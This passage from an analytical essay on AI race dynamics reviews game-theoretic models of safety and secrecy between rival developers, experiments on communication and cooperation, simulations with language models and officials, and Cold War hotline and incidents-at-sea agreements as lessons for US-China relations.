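Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three situations. If a team is fairly content for a rival to build a safe AI, it gains little by taking risks to build one first. Armstrong and colleagues propose lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They also warn that secrecy can undermine trust, so hiding capabilities could make an agreement harder to reach. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share very large profits from AI, which would make losing the race less bad for a team.

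Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so worries less about how dangerous its AI would be if it won. But when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ = 10 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster falls from 1.1 percent with two teams to 0.2 percent with five, because the best of five teams is very unlikely to be weak.

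In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off if it reached AGI. In the model, mergers or binding commitments can help in some circumstances, but mergers between frontier developers would raise the antitrust problem again.

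### When luck decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. They add a number *m*, called decisiveness. If *m* is 0, the winner is random. If *m* is 10, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 73 percent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

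More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a state win. Public capabilities are safer than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private capabilities become safer above a decisiveness of about 6. Luck matters most when two states are almost level. If a small advantage no longer guarantees victory, neither state has much reason to abandon its precautions, which removes most of the harm that disclosure would have done.

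Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with early atomic research. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb could be built soon. American spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 percent of national income by 1944, and the project carried out its first test despite earlier worries that it might ignite the atmosphere.

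They also give examples of how information can affect a race when rivals are close. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave the American satellite programme low priority. The launch in October 1957 changed his mind, and the United States put up its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and had built six bombs by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because Sputnik humiliated the United States as well as informing it, and the superpowers had no need to race South Africa.

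Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both take fewer precautions. This version is probably closer to AI development, in which several companies run powerful models in their own laboratories long before anyone has won.

### Sharing safety methods is different

The teams could share ways of making AI safe instead of information about their capabilities. Suppose they all learn a method that halves the time precautions take, so that a team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged, so this is the same race as one with scores of 2*c* − *s*, in which μ is twice as large. In the two-team example, moving from μ = 1 to μ = 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 63.0 to 27.0 percent if capabilities are private, and from 58.7 to 34.7 percent if they are public.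 In this model, reducing the time precautions take never raises the chance of disaster.

That result depends on the assumption that somebody will build the AI however dangerous it is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, drop the assumption. In their model, two states can use a technology now or wait until they understand it better, and can choose a powerful version or a safer, less powerful one. Better safety methods make each version less dangerous, but may also lead a state to use a version it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

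Suppose a state would refuse to use a system with a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster but would accept 20 percent. Research that lowers the danger from 30 to 20 percent then raises the actual risk from zero to 20 percent. Further research that lowers it to 5 percent is useful, but the state still runs a risk it would not have run before. A more hostile state might have used the system at 30 percent, and then the same research would have reduced the risk from the start. Sharing safety methods is therefore more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, although such rivals are also the least likely to share them.

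Stafford and colleagues also argue that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can win without taking great risks. A hostile state that is slightly behind may have no chance of winning unless it cuts corners on safety, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. But when hostility is moderate or the state behind is not very capable, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

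The leader can also trade its knowledge for a promise of restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the state that is behind promises not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each state keeps the bargain because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. When the rewards for being first are high, though, such a bargain works only for certain gaps between the two states.

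### Information about the danger itself

Rivals can also learn how dangerous a race would be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), examines when that knowledge would change their behaviour. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger.

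The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which it is stable for both to go slowly or for both to accelerate. Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25. Two countries that go slowly expect 6 each, and a country that accelerates alone expects 8 − *c*, so it gains by accelerating if *c*, the loss from the danger, is less than 2. A shared scientific assessment could take the countries out of the prisoner's dilemma by convincing both that the loss is greater than 2, because each would then prefer to go slowly as long as the other does.

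They would still need to trust or check each other, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does best to accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one reckless programme is as dangerous as two, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second might add to the danger. With the numbers above, if it added more than 2 points, a country would prefer to hold back even while its rival raced. So people who see a prisoner's dilemma and those who, like Katzke and Futerman, see a trust dilemma disagree partly about facts that research could settle.

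### Racers who copy success

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues study populations of developers in which more profitable behaviour spreads. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many rounds, and safe developers have higher costs and move more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes how developers earn money during the race by dividing the market in each round according to their speed. Two safe developers finish together and split the final prize.

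*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for one version of this game, where *p* is the chance that a disaster wipes out everything an unsafe developer has earned.

| A developer's payoff | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Only unsafe development is stable if the risk *p* is below 51.5 percent, and only safe development is stable if it is above 92.1 percent. In between, the outcome depends on how many developers are safe at the start. At a risk of 70 percent, for example, safe behaviour spreads if at least about 40 percent of developers are already safe, and dies out otherwise. An agreement could therefore last only if it brought in enough developers at the start.

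The same payoffs show how a voluntary commitment with a penalty might work. At a risk of 30 percent, a developer facing a safe rival earns 85.1 points by being unsafe and 59 by staying safe. Two developers who had agreed to a penalty of more than 26.1 points would both keep their word if each expected the other to. The penalty would have to exceed 42.2 points to make safety the better choice even against an unsafe rival. Abraham and colleagues cite work by Han and others in which rewards, punishments and sanctions between racers promote cooperation.

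*To regulate or not* models a disaster as harming only the developer that skipped precautions. That would fit a case where a faulty product ruins the company that made it, but losing control of an AI system would harm careful developers too.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once. A team cannot slow down after seeing a rival slow down, so information cannot support cooperation. In two models from 2026, firms can watch each other and change their choices in response.

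In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the firms will hold back to stay level with safety research when no government makes them.

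Whether the firms pace or race depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. In the simplest version, the danger per unit of time is constant. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 as it advances and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival advances, and that safety research moves at half a firm's top speed. If the danger is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by slowing down for a while. If safety research moves at 90 percent of top speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this version because a firm that keeps to the safe speed gives up little growth.

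Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. With the numbers above and a danger of 0.9, pacing can continue only if this delay is no more than about 0.61 units of time. At a danger of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within a company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

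This only seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because the information is used differently in the two settings. In a single contest, a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, whereas in a continuing relationship, a firm can use the same knowledge to confirm that its rival is still keeping to the safe speed. An evaluator might be able to confirm that without publishing how the two firms rank.

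Even in a continuing relationship, faster information can backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can stop developing AI but never start again. If news that a firm has stopped reaches its rival too slowly, both may race until a disaster is certain. Faster news makes it possible to stop together, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping.

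This temptation matters most when trust is moderate, meaning that each firm thinks its rival is probably sensible but might be a type that never stops. Faster detection of stops can then destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and that equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still. If trust is low, the firms race no matter how much they can see of each other.

### What the models leave out

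These models are more useful for finding out which assumptions a policy depends on than for forecasting. The case for openness, for instance, is stronger when the rivals are not bitter enemies, when luck plays a large part in the race or when the rivals can respond to what they learn. None of the numbers in the models comes from measurements of a real AI race. Nobody knows where the enmity between the United States and China falls on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 63 percent in the example is not a forecast.

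The models also treat safety as a single quantity that increases with the time a team spends on it. A real developer might spend months on precautions that don't work, or find that a method for controlling its AI also makes the AI more useful. Like the two-by-two tables, most of the models leave out third parties and disagreements within each side.

Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, assume that whatever the teams learn about capabilities is true. Real rivals choose what to reveal, and they can lie. A team that is far ahead wants its rivals to know, because they might give up, but a team that is behind has the same reason to claim a big lead. Khrushchev tried this when he boasted about missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future research.

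Disclosing a capability can also help a rival acquire it, because a successful demonstration proves that it is possible. Disclosure may expose the developer to attack as well. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), the economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. If a developer in such a contest revealed how close it was to AGI, its rival would also learn when to attack.

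## Experiments and simulation games on talk between rivals

People playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperate much more when they talk first, although in theory talk without enforcement should change nothing. Experimenters have tested this since the 1950s by letting only some players talk before the game, which is usually played for small sums of money.

### How much talking helps

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of published experiments and found that communication significantly increased cooperation. A model of pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did, and it got the direction of the effect wrong when the amount of money at stake changed.

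A later meta-analysis pooled 45 results from social dilemmas, situations where each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do. Communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 percent of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, and written messages raised it by 0.46. Communication also helped more in large groups than in small ones.

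For comparison, *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 results, puts the effect of rewards on cooperation at 0.51 and of punishments at 0.70. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but talking seems to work at least as well as paying or fining people.

Two governments in an AI race are a small group, and much of their communication is written. For both reasons, the average effect of 1.01 probably overstates how much communication would help them.

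### Agreements with and without penalties

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by comparing groups that could talk, groups that could punish, and groups that could do both.

Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could invest them privately at a fixed return or put them into a shared resource. As in a fishery, the first tokens put into the resource earned a high return, but each extra one lowered the return for everybody. The group gained most from the resource if it put in 36 tokens in total. Players who thought only of their own earnings would put in 8 each, or 64 in total, leaving the group with 39 percent of the possible gain. At 72 tokens, the gain would be zero.

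In some versions, players could pay a fee to fine another player after seeing what everyone had invested. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the results for games in which each player had 25 tokens, where a cheater could do the most damage. Yield is a percentage of the maximum possible, and the defection rate is how often players broke their agreement.

| What the players could do | Yield | Yield after fines and fees | Defection rate |
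|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | | |
| Talk once | 55% | | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | | 13% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% | |
| Talk once and fine each other | 85% | 67% | |
| Talk, then vote to allow fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

A single discussion more than doubled the groups' yield, although nobody enforced the agreements and each player chose in private. Hobbes's claim that agreements are only words without enforcement did not hold for these groups. When players could fine each other but not talk, the group ended up worse off than with no fines, because players fined each other so often that the cost exceeded the improvement in yield.

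The best result is the hardest to interpret, partly because it covers only groups that voted for fines, which may have been more cooperative to begin with. The experimenters also showed everyone's investments free of charge and deducted the fines themselves. Two governments that agreed on penalties would have to find violations and make each other pay.

In a later experiment by researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities, including Ostrom, participants played a computer game in which they moved figures around a screen to harvest a shared resource. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking again worked better than penalties.

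### Why talking works

Players in Ostrom's experiments usually began by working out how many tokens would earn the group the most, but knowing the best plan does not seem to be enough to change behaviour for long. Ostrom describes a test by Moir in which the experimenter told players the best joint plan. Their behaviour changed in the next round and then went back to what it had been. Isaac, McCue and Plott also gave players the answer in a similar game, and it made no difference.

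Talking also lets people make promises and watch whether the others keep them. When most players kept to the agreement, the rest became more willing to risk keeping to it too. Groups that met before every round could also complain to the whole group about cheating, though they couldn't tell who had cheated because they knew only the total investment. These complaints may be why repeated talks halved the defection rate. Other researchers think discussion makes people feel they belong to one group.

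He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to measure how much each explanation contributes to the effect of communication on cooperation. In their experiment, face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 74 percent of this increase, or roughly 41 points, to people judging whether their opponent was cooperative and acting accordingly. Promises and a greater feeling of closeness would have to account for the rest.

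If that is right, the main benefit of talking is hard to reproduce between governments. A player who meets an opponent is judging the person who will make the decision. A diplomat may be sincere and still represent a leader who intends to cheat, or a government that will lose power before the agreement matters. Meetings between heads of government, or between founders who control their companies, come closer to the experiment.

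### Where the effect weakens

Talking worked less well when there was more to gain by cheating. With 10 tokens each, groups that talked repeatedly reached 99 percent of the best yield, compared with 34 percent for silent groups. With 25 tokens each, groups that talked repeatedly reached only 73 percent. Ostrom compares the first case to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and the second to farmers with chainsaws. An AI developer that expects its next model to automate its research is closer to the second case, because it has a lot to gain by cheating.

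Players also need to see what the others are doing. When experimenters restricted this information in a similar game, groups that could talk found it harder to set up working rules. The players in Ostrom's experiments learned the result of every round immediately, whereas companies can keep a model secret for months.

People are not especially good at judging messages from someone with a reason to mislead them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) lists experiments in which senders revealed more information than theory predicts. Some receivers trusted biased messages too much, while others discounted information too heavily. Intelligence agencies are presumably more suspicious than student subjects, which would make a government harder to fool but also less likely to believe an honest offer.

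Most of these experiments involve individuals, whereas governments and companies act through groups. Trust predicts cooperation less well between groups than between individuals, so a warm relationship between two negotiators may do little to help their sides cooperate.

The participants in Ostrom's baseline games earned $15 to $25 for about an hour. Higher stakes could make a government more or less likely to cheat, because they can raise both the reward for cheating and the losses from a race. The laboratory results are good evidence that people keep some promises they could profitably break, but we can't infer from them how often a government would keep its promises if it thought its survival depended on breaking them.

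### People playing an AI race

In 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played an AI race game in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. When the game ended, the company in front won 100 points, or the two companies split the points if they were level.

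Unsafe development carried a risk only for a company that won or tied. The experimenters set the chance that such a company would lose all its earnings at 10, 60 or 90 percent if it had been unsafe in every round, and at half that if it had been unsafe in half the rounds.

The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People who disliked risk in a separate test weren't significantly safer either. The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. If the two companies were level and the player had just made a safe choice, seeing the rival make an unsafe one was associated with more than 80 percent higher odds of the player choosing unsafely in the next round.

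Players also tended to be safer when they were ahead, but this result is weaker because it was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for how each person played in the first round. The experimenters looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them much.

The players couldn't talk, so we don't know whether a promise would have made them act more safely. After every round they could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. Most proposals for AI companies would provide less openness than that, yet unsafe development was still common. Players could copy the moves they saw, and they copied unsafe ones as well as safe ones. Each player's risk also threatened only that player, and people might behave differently if one player's recklessness could ruin the other.

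### Language models as rivals

Researchers have also begun to use language models as players, which lets them run thousands of games cheaply and read the reasons the models give. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same AI race as the 338 people. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 percent for the human players.

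A model with a humanlike average did not necessarily play like a human, because people used a wide range of strategies while most models repeated a few. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but was right only 22 percent of the time about how a move would change the race. Its choices also depended on which letter stood for the safe option. So it would be a mistake to treat a model's moves as a forecast of what a company would do.

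Lorè and colleagues studied communication directly in 19,200 games between small language models. In half the games, each model wrote the other a one-sentence message before every round. The messages increased mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

But without messages, two of the four models switched between cooperating and defecting in more than 90 percent of rounds, even in a game where cooperation was always the better choice. Averaged over all four models, messages cut switching from 64 to 19 percent. They reduced it at least as much in the prisoner's dilemma, where talk should be useless, as in the stag hunt, where it should help. The main effect of the messages was probably to steady models that had been playing badly, a problem governments don't have in the same form.

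Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a simple version of the security dilemma. In each period, a model could attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The best outcome for a model was to attack alone, and the worst was to be attacked without attacking. Each condition had 80 games.

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
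|---|---|
| Two players, no messages | 65% |
| Two players with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten periods | 100% |

The timing of the attacks suggests that most of the improvement in the second row came from telling the models that they could exchange messages. Almost all the attacks, with or without messages, came in the first period, and a model received its opponent's message only from the second period on, so the models that held back at the start had not yet received any reassurance. Perhaps a prompt that mentions messages leads a model to treat the game as cooperative. Chupilkin instead credits the improvement to signalling and reciprocity.

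The last row matches what theory predicts. If both players know which period is last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. That removes the reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the first. A race to superintelligence has the same problem if both sides think they know when it will end. Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply directly to states.

Rivals also use talk to threaten each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Real leaders have backed down in nuclear crises, as Khrushchev did over Cuba, so the models are probably a poor guide to how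 such a crisis would end. The result is more worrying as a sign of how the models might advise a government in a crisis.

### Exercises with officials and experts

Tabletop exercises use people who know something about AI or government instead of students. In one game, Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years report that international agreements and challenges to them came up repeatedly. Their observations don't isolate the effect of negotiation from everything else that happened in a game.

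TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' decision is a small piece of evidence about how informed people behave under competitive pressure. The higher risk of invasion came from the moderator and the rules of the game, so it isn't evidence of that kind. If the designers are wrong about how China would respond, every group of players will draw the same mistaken conclusion.

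Players in such a game also face few real consequences. A former official won't have to answer to Congress for a generous offer to the Chinese team, or suffer the effects of a war they start. This could make players more trusting or more reckless than they would be in office.

The research organisation RAND runs a larger series called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the organisation had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, in two-hour sessions with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten sessions about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The 119 participants included senior government officials, who are much more like the people who would handle such a crisis than students are.

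However, the RAND exercises look at decisions within one government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing how the United States should respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario in which participants act as a committee of the National Security Council. This is a reasonable way to find out which options American officials would consider and what they would want to know before calling Beijing. But it can't test whether an agreement would hold, because there is no Chinese team to accept it, reject it or cheat.

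## Cold War agreements to communicate

The Cold War, unlike those exercises, involved a rival government that could answer, refuse or lie. The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, one in 1963 and one in 1972, that dealt only with accidents and misunderstandings and did not limit their arsenals.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated mainly through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

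In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders, but negotiations stalled until after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two governments signed the Hotline Agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened that August. The agreement was their first bilateral one on arms control, although it limited no weapons.

The hotline carried written messages rather than phone calls between teletype machines in Washington and Moscow, using a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit. Writing gave leaders more time to think, and Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that a phone call could have led to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations.

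The leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* describes how Johnson assured Kosygin that the American forces rushing to the scene did not threaten Soviet forces in the Mediterranean. American embassies were also passing on the news, but Kosygin heard it first over the hotline. He then relayed Johnson's message to Egypt.

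Two days later, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take military action if the fighting did not stop. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, but he made no threats in his messages and told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended that day.

Simon and Simon give most of the credit for this outcome to level-headed American officials. They can only partly confirm Johnson's later claim that the hotline had eased the crisis. The Soviet Union did not use it for three weeks as the war approached, when it might have been more helpful.

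The line's speed also caused problems. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the leaders' exchange had already moved on, so what he learned came too late to help. A leader who replies within minutes may have to do so before diplomats and spies can report.

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. Nixon used it in the India-Pakistan war of 1971, when his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and again in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Carter used it to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency. Only the 1967 messages are readily available to scholars, so the effect of the later ones is hard to judge. *Was There Really a Red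 Telephone Hotline During the Cold War*, a History.com article, concludes there is no evidence the line ever averted a nuclear disaster.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

At sea, a captain or pilot could start a fight that neither government wanted. In the 1960s Soviet and American warships deliberately bumped each other and practised mock attacks, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a collision between Soviet warships and the American destroyer Walker, which was trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making repeated close passes at the carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew.

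In November 1970, the Soviet Union agreed to talks on incidents at sea, two months after the United States proposed them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The talks took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to the naval staffs, who kept the discussion practical and away from political attention.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, required ships to stay well clear of each other. A ship could still follow a rival's vessel to watch it, but not so closely as to endanger it. The agreement banned mock attacks and interference with carriers launching or recovering aircraft. Captains in sight of each other had to use agreed signals. During the first year, the two navies added their own signalling system, which helped captains understand each other's intentions.

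Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on complaints, and delegations met every year to review them. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol banning mock attacks on the other country's non-military ships.

Pedrozo cites figures of about 100 incidents a year before the agreement and 40 a year two years after it took effect. In October 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war, and no serious incident occurred between them.

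### Other explanations for the fall

The two countries signed the agreement at a summit between Nixon and Brezhnev at the height of détente, the relaxation of tension between them in the 1970s. Leaders who wanted better relations might have told their navies to avoid incidents even without an agreement. The figure of 100 also comes from the period when incidents had alarmed both navies enough to negotiate, so incidents might have become less frequent anyway. New international rules for preventing collisions are a less likely cause of the decline because they did not take effect until 1977.

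The years after détente are a better test. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a dispute in April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise. Two more incidents followed. The head of the American navy considered postponing the annual meeting, but a legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation went to Moscow in May as planned, though it refused to join in lavish social events.

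The meetings continued under President Reagan, although his government postponed the 1985 one by six months after an American officer was killed in East Germany. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, reported that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. An American diplomat who attended two meetings in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the agreement and promise to punish him.

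These changes in conduct followed particular complaints, so they are stronger evidence than the fall from 100 to 40. Lehman served a president who disliked détente, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of one of its agreements. But the evidence comes from a few American officials, and without yearly counts for the 1980s we can't tell how much the meetings reduced incidents overall. Détente probably helped produce the agreement and the early fall, but it can't explain why both navies were still responding to complaints years after it ended.

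The Chinese historian Zhang argues that the agreement did not ease tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation". This describes its limits fairly, since both navies could still build as many ships as they liked. But changing the form is still useful if the old form might have started a war.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China made similar arrangements in 1998. They set up a hotline between their leaders, and their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for yearly talks on safety at sea. The agreement did not include a signalling system like the one the United States had with the Soviet Union.

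On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline went unanswered after the collision, as they had after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Officials did not discuss the collision under the 1998 maritime agreement until September.

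In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulated attacks, and adopted signals that other Pacific navies also used. They added rules for aircraft the following year, but dangerous encounters continued. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

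### Why Beijing may see the rules as a licence

International law gives a coastal state rights over the resources within 200 miles of its shore. The United States holds that foreign navies may still operate and gather intelligence there. China claims wider rights and regards American surveillance in this zone as a threat to its security.

Rules on how American and Chinese ships should pass each other imply that the American ship is allowed to be there. They also make its mission safer, and so easier to repeat. This is a form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe, in which better safety leads a state to do more of something dangerous. If China wants the Americans to leave, it may see some value in keeping encounters dangerous. A U.S. Naval Institute article quotes the American admiral Samuel Paparo as saying that Beijing wants "tense, uncomfortable situations" for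 this reason.

The Soviet Union had less reason to object. Its navy operated around the world, including off both American coasts, so the rules protected its own crews on similar missions. It also gained prestige from an agreement that treated it as the American navy's equal. When Pedrozo wrote in 2012, China's navy had no such global reach, and rules for these encounters would mostly have protected Americans. He opposed a similar agreement with China, partly because it would have raised the Chinese navy's standing. He also pointed out that most of the harassment came from fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

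Chinese officials may have had other reasons for not answering. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists several explanations that researchers offered for the refusal in 2023. One was that the Chinese military saw such measures as normalising "increasingly brazen behavior". Another was that Chinese officers try to avoid being blamed for a mistake and do not want to take bad news to their leaders. Beijing has also cut off military contacts to show displeasure, often over Taiwan.

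None of these explanations comes from the people who decided not to answer the calls. Not all Chinese officers reject such agreements. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

### What made communication work

| | Soviet-American hotline | Incidents at Sea Agreement | US-China arrangements since 1998 |
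|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed rules and signals | No | Yes | Mostly added in 2014 and 2015 |
| Who talks | Leaders | Naval officers and attachés | Leaders and defence officials |
| Regular meetings | No | Yearly, with one long delay | Planned yearly, but China has broken off military contacts |
| Response in a crisis | Both sides answered in 1967 | Meeting held after the invasion of Afghanistan | Calls unanswered in 1999, 2001 and 2023 |

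Agreed signals let a captain show what he intends without inventing a message under pressure. Working-level contacts allow people who understand the problem to settle it before it reaches a president, who would find it harder to back down. Regular meetings give each side a reason to record violations and raise them later instead of retaliating at once. The meetings between the Americans and the Soviets also kept complaints private, and the American navy had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers it planned to discuss there. Today one side often publicises an encounter straight away, and it is much harder for an admiral to admit a mistake that millions have watched on video.

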